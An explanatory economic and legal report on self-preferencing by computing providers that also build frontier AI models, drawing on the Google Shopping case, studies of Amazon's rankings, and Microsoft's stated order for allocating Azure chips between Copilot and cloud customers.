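# Self-Preferencing by Computing Providers That Also Build Frontier AI Models

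## What self-preferencing is and when it pays

Self-preferencing occurs when a firm that supplies or ranks its rivals treats its own competing product better than theirs. The textbook case is a search engine that lists its own shopping service above rival services. In artificial intelligence, the worry is mostly about compute, meaning the specialised chips, data centres and power that AI models need. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX rent compute to AI developers and also build models that compete with those developers' models. Economists call such a firm an integrated supplier because it sells both an input (upstream) and a product made with that input (downstream).

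Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors about this when it listed its shares in November 2026. It wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

In its guidelines on how dominant firms exclude competitors, the European Commission (2026) lists self-preferencing, or "more favourable treatment of the dominant undertaking's own products", under a separate heading from refusal to supply. The guidelines, adopted on 3 September 2026, are the Commission's first on the subject, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026). Article 102 binds only firms that hold a dominant position, so a cloud company with strong competitors could favour its own models without breaching it.

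### From chips to applications

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. The staff report that followed, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), divides the industry into four layers.

The bottom layer consists of chips that perform many calculations in parallel. Developers need them to train a model and then to run it for users, which engineers call inference. Nvidia's chips, known as GPUs, began as graphics processors. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, while Amazon has Trainium and Inferentia, and Microsoft has Maia. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia chips, so a developer who wants to switch to another company's chips has to rework code as well as end a contract.

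The next layer is the data centre. Thousands of chips are of little use without fast networking between them, cooling and a lot of electricity, and few firms can pay for all that. Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in one quarter of 2024, nearly all of it for cloud and AI. Cloud companies rent out this capacity, and their customers wait when it runs short. FTC staff cite reports from 2023 of AI developers who waited months for servers.

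Models come next, and they take large amounts of computing power and data to build. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected that to rise to $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. One of the cloud companies told the FTC that the quality of results was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources". Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Developers also pay people to rank a model's answers, often through outside contractors. Those contractors are one kind of data intermediary, a firm through which developers obtain data, labels or models. Some of these firms have owners who compete with those firms' customers.

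The top layer consists of applications, such as ChatGPT and the AI features in search engines and office software. Cloud companies are involved here too, because they sell other firms' models to their own customers and keep a fee. Lichtenberg reports from the prospectus that Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue from such sales between January and September 2026. A cloud company can therefore be both a rival's supplier and the intermediary between that rival and its customers.

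In December 2026 the main firms stand as follows.

| Firm | Chips | Data centres | Models and applications | Position towards rival developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs TPUs | Rents out (Google Cloud) | Gemini; search | Supplies Anthropic and owns 13.4% of it |
| Microsoft | Designs Maia | Rents out (Azure) | Own models; Copilot | Supplies and has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic |
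| Amazon | Designs Trainium | Rents out (AWS) | Nova | Supplies Anthropic and owns 14.6% of it |
| SpaceX | Uses Nvidia's | Rents out | Grok | Supplies Anthropic |
| Nvidia | Designs GPUs | Mainly equips other firms' | Nemotron | Supplies most of them; has invested in Anthropic |
| Meta | Uses Nvidia's and its own | Mainly for its own use | Own models; Facebook, Instagram | Competitor |
| OpenAI | Uses Nvidia's and others' | Rents from Microsoft and others | GPT models; ChatGPT | Customer and competitor |
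| Anthropic | Uses Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's | Rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX | Claude | Customer and competitor |

The ownership percentages come from Anthropic's listing, as reported by Lichtenberg. SpaceX, the rocket company, is the newest supplier on the list. It rents about 325,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic, initially for $1.25 billion a month, according to The Next Web's report on SpaceX's listing documents.

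### Three kinds of conduct

People use "self-preferencing" for several things a computing supplier might do to a rival, and evidence that would settle one accusation may be useless for another.

Internal priority means that a firm serves its own teams first when capacity is short, whether or not it wants to hurt anyone. Anthropic's prospectus also warns that cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Companies list such risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that a provider has done this. Better evidence would be allocation records, or executives' accounts of how they divided scarce chips, compared with what outside customers had requested. Comparing the AI laboratory's wait with that of a similar-sized customer that builds no models, such as a bank, would help show whether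 rivalry was a factor. If both waited equally long, the provider was serving its own needs first, and rivalry does not explain the delay.

The more serious charge is foreclosure, in which the supplier refuses, degrades or overprices an input so that a rival competes less well. US merger policy has the fullest list of methods. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 5*, which covers mergers between firms and the suppliers of their rivals, includes outright denial, lower quality, worse terms, less reliable access and delays in passing on features or technical information. Some methods leave few traces, such as the late deliveries and subtly reduced support that a federal appeals court mentioned in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina. To establish foreclosure, an investigator would look for signs that the supplier treated the rival worse than comparable customers who are not rivals,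 and that it gave up profit to do so. The Department considers internal planning documents that discuss limiting a rival's access "highly probative" and their absence less informative. Past refusals also count as evidence.

In the third kind of conduct, a supplier uses secrets it learned while serving a rival. This can happen without a shortage or a refusal to supply. The FTC staff found that the partnerships gave cloud companies access to information about their partners' models and development methods, joint chip designs, finances, customer usage and revenue. They also found that some agreements may let the two sides place engineers in each other's companies. Anthropic told investors that its marketplace arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms".

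Cloud providers' access to rivals' information is therefore well documented, but their use of it is not. The FTC staff wrote only that cloud companies "may be able to" build competing products with what they learn, and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Proving use would take access logs, staff who moved from the hosting side to the model-building side, or a product decision traceable to a rival's data. Harm can occur before any information is used. The Department of Justice points out that a firm that fears for its secrets may turn to a supplier it likes less and become a weaker competitor as a result.

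None of this conduct is harmful in every case. Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, argue that self-preferencing does little damage where developers have good alternatives, and note that the large clouds' model marketplaces already carry many outside models. In their view, the problems authorities had identified by mid-2025 concerned how the market might develop, not anything that had already happened. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that gave their project support or input. The argument about alternatives still stands on its own merits, and it bears on whether refusing to supply a rival pays.

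### The incentive test

Turning away a large customer costs money. When would a supplier that cares only about its total profit do it anyway? Refusing a rival pays when

*aM + V > U + sP*

The left side holds the gains from refusal and the right side the costs, all in the same currency and over the same period.

- *a* is the diversion ratio, the share of the customers lost by the rival who move to the supplier's own product.
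- *M* is the profit the supplier would make if it won all of the rival's customers.
- *V* is the value of the freed capacity in the supplier's own use. It should leave out the capacity that serves customers won from the rival, since *M* already allows for them.
- *U* is the profit lost on the sale.
- *s* is the share of the rival that the supplier owns.
- *P* is the profit the rival loses.

The numbers below are invented. *U* is 10 and *M* is 40 in every case. Starting with the third, each case keeps the features of the one above it.

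| Invented case | Gain (*aM + V*) | Cost (*U + sP*) | Does refusal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few customers switch to the supplier: *a* = 0.2, *V* = 0, *s* = 0 | 8 | 10 | No |
| More of them switch: *a* = 0.4 | 16 | 10 | Yes |
| The supplier owns 14% of the rival, which would lose 50 | 16 | 17 | No |
| Capacity is scarce: *V* = 5 | 21 | 17 | Yes |
| The rival replaces three quarters of the capacity elsewhere: *a* = 0.1, *P* = 12.5 | 9 | 11.75 | No |

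In the first two cases, a supplier has a reason to refuse only if *a* is above 0.25, which is *U* divided by *M*. This requires its model to be a close enough substitute for the rival's that enough people would choose it instead.

The stake adds 14% of 50, or 7, to the cost of refusal, which is just enough to make refusal unprofitable. With a stake under 12%, refusal would still have been profitable. Amazon's and Google's actual holdings in Anthropic are close to the 14% in this example. Their shares carry no votes, as Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) specifies for the class of stock held mainly by its strategic business partners, so *s* measures financial interest, not control. At the offer price of $83 a share, Google's holding was worth about $147 billion by Lichtenberg's figures, so a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Google nearly $15 billion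 on paper.

Scarcity raises *V*, which also makes the supplier's motive harder to infer. The test can be rearranged as (*aM − sP*) + (*V − U*) > 0, where the second bracket has nothing to do with rivalry. If *V* is greater than *U*, the supplier does better to keep its chips even when the customer is a hospital, for which *a* and *s* are both zero. This is pure internal priority. Only the first bracket gives the supplier a reason to treat a rival worse than the hospital. A refusal during a shortage is therefore weak evidence of intent, whereas a refusal while chips sit idle would be strong evidence of foreclosure. A queue of other buyers has a similar effect to scarcity inside the firm, because the supplier can resell what it withholds, which reduces *U*.

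A rival with other suppliers loses fewer customers, so fewer reach the refusing firm. In the last row, *a* and *P* both fall to a quarter of their earlier values. The smaller *P* weakens the restraint from the stake, but the smaller *a* matters more, and refusal is no longer profitable. Anthropic has spread its purchases across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, and an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks this gives it more room for error than a smaller laboratory would have. The same analyst distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power and permits and is running. In a general shortage, running capacity may not be available anywhere at short notice. Scarcity then both raises *V* and removes the rival's alternatives.

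Competition agencies work with quantities like these. The International Competition Network (2024), an association of such agencies, lists diversion ratios and profit margins among the data they can use to assess a merged firm's ability and incentive to harm competition. But US courts have rejected the agencies' calculations in a series of merger trials, as Salop and Sturiale (2023) recount in *Vertical Merger Enforcement in the Draft Merger Guidelines*. When the government tried to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner, the judge accepted that the added incentive to foreclose was too small to matter. The inputs are even harder to estimate for AI firms, because outsiders can easily look up only one of the six quantities, *s*.

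The test also treats refusal as all or nothing. A supplier that delays a tenth of an order might lose 1 in profit but gain 2 if the delay fell in the week of the rival's product launch and the rival lost 5% of its customers as a result. The Department of Justice therefore asks whether lost profits would rule out the full range of likely strategies. It gives little weight to speculative claims that a firm would hold back to protect its reputation. Reputation may matter more in computing, where a few AI developers place very large orders and each can watch how a supplier treats the others. The test also assumes fixed prices, unlike the formal model of foreclosure, and ignores the old argument that a monopolist can collect its whole profit through the price of the input.

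Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that competitive pressure might lead AI producers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, and that concentration might let them take fuller account of the risks. Would rules that stop compute owners from favouring their own models lead developers to build frontier models, the most capable of their time, more carefully or more hurriedly?

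## Google Shopping and Amazon's own brands: what has been measured

Most of the evidence on self-preferencing concerns Google's search results and Amazon's store. Outsiders can see what those two companies show users, and can often count what users do next, but they can't see how a cloud company allocates its chips.

### Google's shopping box

A comparison shopping service, such as PriceRunner or Kelkoo, gathers offers from online shops and sends users to those shops to buy. It therefore depends on visitors, many of whom arrive from Google. Google entered this business in Europe in 2004 with Froogle, which did poorly. In 2006, someone at Google wrote in an internal document that "Froogle simply doesn't work".

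From 2008 Google put results from its own comparison-shopping service in a box at or near the top of the search page, with pictures and prices. Rival services could appear only as ordinary blue links, which Google's ranking algorithms could demote. One of these algorithms, Panda, demotes pages with little original content, which puts comparison sites at a disadvantage because they consist mostly of other shops' offers. Google did not apply the algorithms to its own box. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google and Alphabet v Commission (Google Shopping)* (2024) records that the European Commission objected to Google applying different rules to its own service and its rivals, not to the box or the ranking criteria in themselves.

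The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017 for favouring its own comparison shopping service in search results. Its announcement, *Antitrust* (2017), reported that even the best-placed rival appeared on average only on page four of the results. The top result on page one receives about 35% of clicks, and the first result on page two about 1%. After the practice began, traffic to Google's service rose 45-fold in the United Kingdom, 35-fold in Germany, 19-fold in France, and between 14-fold and 29-fold in the Netherlands, Spain and Italy. Traffic to certain rivals dropped suddenly, by 80% in France, 85% in the United Kingdom and up to 92% in Germany.

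The growth figures are weaker evidence than the sudden drops in traffic, since a service that starts small can grow 45-fold for many reasons. The drops followed Google's demotions, and the Commission found that other factors could not account for them. It also had evidence on the effect of position alone. When the first result moved to third place, it lost about half its clicks, even though the page was just as relevant.

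In 2021 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, upheld the fine but found no proof of even potential harm to competition among general search engines, according to the press release *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024). The Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal in September 2024, ending the company's seven-year challenge to the fine.

Google's main legal argument was that its rivals were in effect demanding access to the box. If so, the Commission had to meet the strict test for a refusal to supply, which comes from *Bronner*, a 1998 case about a newspaper delivery network. Under that test, the refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that asks for access, it must have no objective justification, and the infrastructure must be indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. The judges replied that the strict test did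 not apply because rivals already had access to Google's results pages, on worse terms than Google gave itself. They reasoned that an order to treat existing users fairly intrudes less on an owner's property and freedom of contract than an order to open up something it built for its own use.

The judges did not ban self-preferencing in general. They wrote that a dominant firm does not automatically compete unfairly when it treats its own products better, and they relied on three circumstances of this market:

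- Comparison services needed Google's traffic, because visits attract merchants and merchants attract more visits.
- Users concentrate on the first three to five results and assume that the most visible ones are the most relevant.
- Rivals could not effectively replace the lost visits through apps, text advertisements or other search engines.

### Equal treatment in practice

The Commission ordered Google to treat rivals no less favourably than itself and let Google decide how. From 28 September 2017, Google ran an auction for places in the shopping box. *Antitrust remedies in digital markets*, by the law firm Hausfeld, describes how Google also moved its own comparison website into a separate business unit, Google Shopping Europe. That unit bids against rival comparison services for places in the box.

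By some measures, Google's changes to its shopping box helped rival comparison services. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, told the European Parliament in 2018 that rivals' offers appeared in at least a third of the box's slots, up from 15% in March. Their share of clicks had risen from 2.5% in February to 6.1%, according to Ecommerce News, in *EU: Google has improved Google Shopping*. She later said that 75% of queries showed at least one rival in the box and that 40% of clicks went to a merchant whose offer a rival had placed. But Kelkoo's chief executive, whom PYMNTS quoted alongside her, saw "no meaningful change" in the number of people using comparison services other than Google's.

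Both could be right, because a click in the box usually takes the shopper straight to the merchant, so a rival can win an auction without gaining a visitor to its own site. Search Engine Land's *European antitrust chief says Google's auction-based shopping remedy not working* reports that Vestager said in November 2019 that the changes had essentially failed to bring rivals more traffic. MediaPost's *Google still serves more than half of UK shopping* describes a later survey, which found that advertisers had placed 47% of British shopping advertisements without going directly through Google. Rival comparison sites accounted for only 19% of all the advertisements, and most of the other 28% came from marketing agencies.

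In *Supporting a dynamic online shopping industry in Europe*, Google argues in its defence that more than 700 groups of comparison services now place advertisements and receive billions of clicks, and that the Commission would have acted if the system did not work. The second argument is weakened by the Commission's reply to a Swedish court that it had never taken a position on whether Google had complied.

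That exchange took place in a damages case brought by PriceRunner, which the payments company Klarna has since bought. In July 2026 the Patent and Market Court in Stockholm ordered Google to pay about 14.3 billion kronor (roughly €1.3 billion) plus interest. Google had argued that the abuse ended in September 2017, but the judges found that it had continued. *Did Google's 2017 'fix' Actually Fix Anything?* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026) sets out their reasons. Google's box was still at the top of the page, and users still treated it as Google's own comparison service. Google confirmed that it had made no material change to the demotion algorithms in response to the 2017 decision. Unpaid traffic to rivals stayed low while traffic through the box kept growing, although Google declined to produce its own traffic figures. Google disagrees with the judgment, and an appeal is likely. *Google Says Shopping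 Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse* (Janes, 2026) reports that Google told a tribunal in a separate case in June 2026 that it had ended the conduct.

The amount of harm is much less certain than its existence. PriceRunner had asked for about 64 billion kronor before interest. The two sides' accounts of what would have happened without the abuse differed so much that the court adopted neither and made its own estimate. A German court awarded about €465 million to another comparison service, Idealo, which had claimed more than €3.3 billion, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Google Shopping v Idealo*.

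The latest decision rests on a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which forbids large platforms that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other firms. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule on Google Search (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The rest of the €890 million concerned Google's app store. The full decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers services including comparison shopping, flights, hotels, translation, sports results and games.

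This time the Commission had to show that Google ranks or displays a distinct service of its own alongside search results, that other firms offer similar services there, and that Google treats its own better. It did not have to prove harm. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* (2026) reports that the Commission also does not count it as equal treatment if a rival must, without good reason, become Google's business partner to get equal prominence. That finding bears on the old auction. The fine was about 0.13% of the worldwide turnover of Google's parent company, against a legal maximum of 10%.

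Google had 60 days to comply, either by giving similar services the same prominence as its own or by removing the special prominence of its own. By July it had begun to test new layouts, which the Commission called "substantial progress towards compliance". The decision does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results, but talks about them were continuing.

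The newer procedure was faster. The first case opened in November 2010 and became final in September 2024, while the second ran from March 2024 to July 2026. But the dispute over how Google displays shopping results has lasted more than fifteen years, even though anyone with a browser can inspect the page.

### Amazon's rankings and the default seller

Amazon competes with the independent sellers who pay to use its shop. It sells other manufacturers' goods as a retailer and has its own brands, such as Amazon Basics. Other firms have raised similar complaints about its delivery business. Italy's competition authority fined Amazon €1.1 billion in 2021 and imposed remedies aimed at self-preferencing in logistics (Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn, *Remedies for Self Preferencing*, 2026).

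Every study of Amazon has to deal with the possibility that a higher rank reflects quality the researcher cannot see. Suppose Amazon's batteries appear third in a search and a rival's batteries, with the same price and rating, appear ninth. Amazon may be favouring itself, or its software may rank the rival's lower because customers return them more often, which no outsider can check.

For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) recruited a panel of shoppers who installed a browser extension that recorded the products each search returned and their positions. Amazon's brands ranked higher than other products with similar prices, ratings and other visible features. The advantage was 30% to 60% as large as that of sponsored products, whose sellers pay Amazon for a better position. This is good evidence that Amazon's brands get more prominence than their visible features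 would predict, but it cannot show how much of the gap comes from favouritism, because hidden differences in quality could explain some or all of it.

Jeffries and Yin (2021), journalists working for the news organisation The Markup, had found a similar pattern in a larger set of searches. For *Amazon Puts Its Own "Brands" First Above Better-Rated Products*, they ran about 3,500 popular searches. Amazon's own brands and products sold exclusively on Amazon made up about 6% of the products in their sample but took nearly 20% of the top positions. They could not see sales or returns either, so the same doubt applies.

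Another approach is to examine how well products sell at the rank they were given. *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2023) calls this an outcome-based test and compares it with controlling for visible features. If Amazon's batteries deserve third place, they should sell about as well there as a rival's product would. If they sell worse, Amazon has probably placed them too high. This test is useful because shoppers' choices reflect some of the quality that researchers cannot measure. However, it needs sales data and can mislead when a better position helps some products more than others.

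Studies of the "Buy Box" remove part of the problem because they compare sellers of the same item. When several sellers offer an identical kettle, Amazon chooses one as the default. A shopper who presses the main purchase button buys from that seller, usually without looking at the others. Angwin and Mattu (*Amazon Says It Puts Customers First. But Its Pricing Algorithm Doesn't*, 2016) tracked 250 frequently bought products over several weeks for the news organisation ProPublica. About three quarters of the time, the default went to Amazon or to a seller that paid for Amazon's delivery services, even when much cheaper offers were available.

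Every seller offers the same kettle, so its quality cannot explain the choice of seller. Service can differ, though, and a shopper might reasonably pay more for faster delivery or for a seller who handles returns well. ProPublica's comparison also grouped Amazon with the sellers who pay for its delivery services, so it shows a preference for Amazon's delivery network at least as much as for Amazon's own retail offers.

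Lee and Musolff (2021), in *Entry into Two-Sided Markets Shaped by Platform-Guided Search*, combined data on sales with data on which offer Amazon had recommended, and modelled how shoppers choose, how sellers set prices and whether new sellers enter. Many shoppers considered only the recommended offer. Amazon's algorithm responded strongly to price and also favoured Amazon's own offers. But shoppers preferred Amazon's offers too, and Lee and Musolff estimated that this favouritism raised consumer welfare by about $4.5 billion. The benefit would disappear if the advantage led Amazon to raise its prices enough. They found no evidence that the favouritism harmed consumers by deterring new sellers.

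That result depends on the model correctly describing why people buy from Amazon. If some shoppers choose Amazon out of habit, or because its offer has always been the default, the preference it estimates may partly reflect the effect of past prominence.

### Which products Amazon chose to sell

A platform can also use its position to decide which markets to enter. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with complementors*, collected data on about 164,000 products that independent sellers offered on Amazon's American site. Ten months later, Amazon had started selling about 3% of them itself. The figure covers cases where Amazon sold the same product, not cases where it made a copy under its own brand.

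Amazon was more likely to enter where products were popular and well rated, and less likely where sellers had to put in more effort to make a product grow. To estimate the effects of entry, Zhu and Liu matched the products Amazon had entered with similar ones it had left alone. Shipping became cheaper and demand rose, but the affected sellers became less inclined to expand on Amazon. Matching has the same weakness as the ranking studies. If Amazon picked products that were about to grow in demand for reasons the researchers could not see, some of that growth would have happened anyway.

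Zhu and Liu's study cannot settle whether Amazon used its sellers' private data to choose products, because it measured success with information from Amazon's public pages. A competitor without inside knowledge could have picked much the same products. More direct evidence comes from people who worked at Amazon. In *Amazon Scooped Up Data From Its Own Sellers to Launch Competing Products*, published in the Wall Street Journal, Mattioli (2020) reported that employees had used data on independent sellers' sales to develop Amazon's own brands. In one example, they studied a small company's car-boot organiser before Amazon launched its own version. Amazon said that its policy forbade this and that it would investigate. In 2022 it promised the European Commission that its retail business would not use non-public data about independent sellers. The Commission closed its case on the basis of this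 and other promises, without finding that Amazon had broken the law.

### Whether shoppers gain or lose

Favouritism can harm rivals without harming customers, at least for a while. Whether it harms customers depends on what it is compared with, as an invented example shows. A shopper would pay up to $12 for either of two charging cables. Amazon's costs $8 and a rival's costs $10. If a regulator removes Amazon's cable, the shopper buys the rival's and is $2 worse off. Now suppose a better cable, worth $15 to the same shopper and priced at $10, is on page two of the search results because Amazon's cable has taken its place. The shopper gains $4 from Amazon's cable but would have gained $5 from the better one, so the favouritism costs the shopper $1. If the regulator corrects the ranking and leaves Amazon's cable on sale, the shopper gets that dollar back. Banning Amazon's brands would also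 get it back, but would hurt every shopper who prefers the cheaper cable.

In a later experiment, *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay used a browser extension to hide Amazon's brands from a randomly chosen group of shoppers. Those shoppers mostly bought products with similar visible features instead. The researchers estimated that removing the brands slightly reduced consumer welfare in the short run. Random assignment solves the problem of hidden quality for this question, because the two groups of shoppers differed only by chance. The experiment is less informative about long-run effects, because rival manufacturers did not know that the extension had hidden Amazon's brands from a few shoppers and so had no reason to change their prices or introduce new products.

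Gutierrez (2021) studied broader interventions in *The Welfare Consequences of Regulating Amazon*, using a model of the whole marketplace in which Amazon both sets fees and sells goods. The same regulation helped consumers in some product categories and hurt them in others. Consumers valued both product variety and Prime, Amazon's subscription for fast delivery, so rules that eliminated either made them worse off. Amazon could also respond to a ban on one practice by changing its fees. Increasing competition in delivery services while preserving Prime and product variety looked more promising.

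These estimates seriously weaken the argument that separating Amazon's shop from its own products would benefit shoppers immediately. They do less to address the concern about innovation. The sellers Zhu and Liu studied cut back after Amazon entered their markets, and a study of current purchases can't measure what shoppers lose when products are never developed.

The main American case against Amazon puts little of its weight on its own brands. The Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued in September 2023. They allege that Amazon punishes sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere, and that it in effect makes sellers use its delivery services if they want their products to qualify for Prime. They also allege that it fills search results with advertisements and ranks its own products above ones that it knows to be better. That last claim, if the agency can prove it, would go beyond any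 of the ranking studies, because it concerns what Amazon knew about quality. Amazon denies breaking the law and argues that its practices keep prices low and service reliable. In September 2024 the judge, John Chun, allowed the federal claims to proceed and dismissed some of the states' claims. He has scheduled the trial for February 2027 and will deal with remedies separately if Amazon loses. (Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement with the agency in 2025 was about how it signed people up for Prime, which is another matter.)

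### From rankings to chips

Computing providers resemble Google and Amazon in that they control something their rivals need and learn things about those rivals that the public does not know. A cloud company can see a customer's use of computing power grow well before the customer announces a product, much as Amazon can see a seller's orders. The Court of Justice's distinction between refusing access and giving it on worse terms could also matter, because a cloud company that serves a rival badly would look more like Google than one that never served it. But the company would have to be dominant first. Google had more than 90% of general search in most European countries, and no cloud company has a market share close to that.

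The cost of self-preferencing differs greatly between Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Google can move a link from page one to page four for almost nothing, and it charged nothing for the link, so *U*, the profit lost on the sale in the incentive test, was close to zero. Google needed only a small gain from its own shopping service to come out ahead. Amazon gives up a seller's fee when a shopper chooses Amazon Basics, but it earns the retail margin on the same purchase. SpaceX would give up $1.25 billion a month in revenue if it turned Anthropic away.

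*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models this difference formally. A supplier sells access to AI models and also competes with the applications built on them. It gains customers when it gives rivals slower or less reliable service, but loses access fees when those rivals leave. Worse treatment is profitable only if the gain exceeds the loss. The access price multiplies the entire loss, so when access is free, as an ordinary Google listing is, lost fees do not restrain the supplier. The model has a single supplier and does not cover chip shortages, but its result on price should still roughly apply to them, with the supplier losing more by treating a rival badly the more that rival pays.

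Chips also differ from rankings because a chip that serves one user is unavailable to another. Only one result can come first on a search page, but Google can produce another page for the next user at almost no cost. When a data centre is full, its operator has to turn someone away, so a shortage can explain why a rival laboratory waits for chips, though it could never explain Google's demotions. The Amazon studies are hard to interpret because researchers cannot observe some differences in product quality. Studies of chip allocation would have a similar problem, because researchers cannot observe how much the supplier's own uses for its chips are worth.

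Researchers would also have far less data than the Commission had in the Google case, where it analysed about 1.7 billion search queries. A cloud company may have only a handful of customers that build frontier models, each with its own confidential contract, so there is no large sample of similar customers to compare. Besanson notes that poor service is hard to detect after the fact, since it can mean slower responses or lower usage limits. It is easier to detect in finished models that a cloud company offers through its marketplace. An outsider with an account could send the same request thousands of times to the company's own model and to a rival's and record the delays, although the two models may run at different speeds for technical reasons. There is no such test for the chips themselves, so researchers would have to rely on allocation records and executives' accounts.

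## Microsoft: dividing Azure's capacity between customers, Copilot and OpenAI

Microsoft rents out chips through its cloud, Azure, and also sells Copilot, a family of AI assistants built into Office, the programming site GitHub and other products. Copilot competes with assistants from companies that rent Azure's chips, including OpenAI, whose models power much of Copilot. Outsiders know a fair amount about these arrangements because American officials have read the contracts and Microsoft's chief financial officer has told investors how the company divides its chips.

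### The contracts the FTC staff read

The FTC staff report of January 2025 covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. It draws on contracts and internal papers up to September 2024. The staff anonymised much of what they quoted to protect business secrets, so readers often cannot tell which partnership a finding concerns. The sums below come from public reports that the staff collected.

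| Partnership | Invested | Cloud spending the developer promised | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | Share of profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion | Non-voting shares |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | Non-voting shares |

Much of the money went back to the investor as payment for computing, which the staff call circular spending. This limits what the investor can lose. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. That makes *U* smaller in the incentive test. The cloud companies also had rights to some of the developers' revenue.

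Several contracts restricted how AI developers could deal with other clouds. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed this in 2023. By 2020 Microsoft had built a supercomputer that only OpenAI could use. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model independently before launching it on its partner's cloud.

The cloud companies also had some influence over their AI partners' decisions. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The staff noted that companies had used such rights to different extents.

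A few of the documents describe more than access to confidential information. One cloud company could see the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. At least one tracked how often customers used its own models rather than other firms', and used those figures in business decisions. Another described partnerships as "a bridge" until its own model became competitive.

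These documents do not prove that anyone misused a secret, because the contracts gave cloud companies rights to some of the technology. Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's work were especially broad. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work itself. OpenAI had therefore agreed to share much of what Microsoft learned from its rival.

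The staff discussed possible harms, including the use of partners' confidential information, in a separate section headed "areas to watch". A cloud company might limit the computing power it offers to its partner's rivals. Developers might also find it harder to change clouds. OpenAI agreed to move to Azure in July 2019, and its public code suggests that the move was still under way 17 months later. The staff did not conclude that the partnerships had harmed competition, and wrote that finding out would require evidence from companies outside the study.

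They did find signs that small developers were going without chips. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in bursts and could not commit to long contracts. An internal document also contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips. The cloud companies may have preferred customers who committed for longer, so these documents are better evidence of a shortage than of foreclosure.

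In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) dissented from the section on possible harms in the agency's staff report, and fellow commissioner Andrew Ferguson joined her. She wrote that the staff had advanced public knowledge of how these partnerships work, although she did not agree with everything in the report. She gave little reasoning of her own against the section and referred readers to a separate statement by Ferguson. She suggested future research on whether contracts between such companies restrict free speech.

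### Copilot first, Azure last

In January 2026 an analyst told Microsoft's executives that investors were worried, because spending on chips and data centres was growing faster than expected and Azure perhaps more slowly. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, answered by explaining where the chips go. According to Microsoft's transcript of the call (2026), the company assigns them in this order:

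1. Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, to keep up with rising sales and use.
2. Research and product development, including chips for the AI specialists Microsoft has hired.
3. Azure's customers, who get "the remainder".

Hood said that if all the AI chips that came online between July and December 2025 had gone to Azure, its growth would have been "over 40". Azure actually grew by 39% in the last quarter of 2025.

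That small gap is a poor guide to how many chips Azure went without, because "over 40" has no upper limit. Azure's revenue passed $100 billion in the year to June 2026, up 41%, according to figures in Microsoft's July transcript (2026). That implies an average of about $18 billion a quarter the year before, so even one percentage point of growth is worth roughly $180 million a quarter. A chip that Microsoft switched on in mid-December could also have earned only two weeks' revenue before the quarter closed, so Microsoft could have kept a large share of its new chips with little visible effect on that quarter's growth.

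Hood's order can apply fully only to chips that no customer has reserved. She told analysts on the same call that many of the chips Microsoft was buying were already under contract for most of their useful lives, and that some of its largest customers had contracts covering a chip's whole life. Customers with such contracts are fairly safe from losing capacity to Copilot as it grows. Those who rent chips as they need them, much like the start-ups in the FTC documents, are the most exposed.

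Hood had given a similar account three months earlier, in October 2025. She said the shortage affected Azure most because Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's security products and GitHub had priority, according to the Chinese summary in StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. Nadella defended turning some customers away. "We have to fund our own R&D and model capability," he said, adding that whenever Microsoft turned down some business, he felt better the next day, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*.

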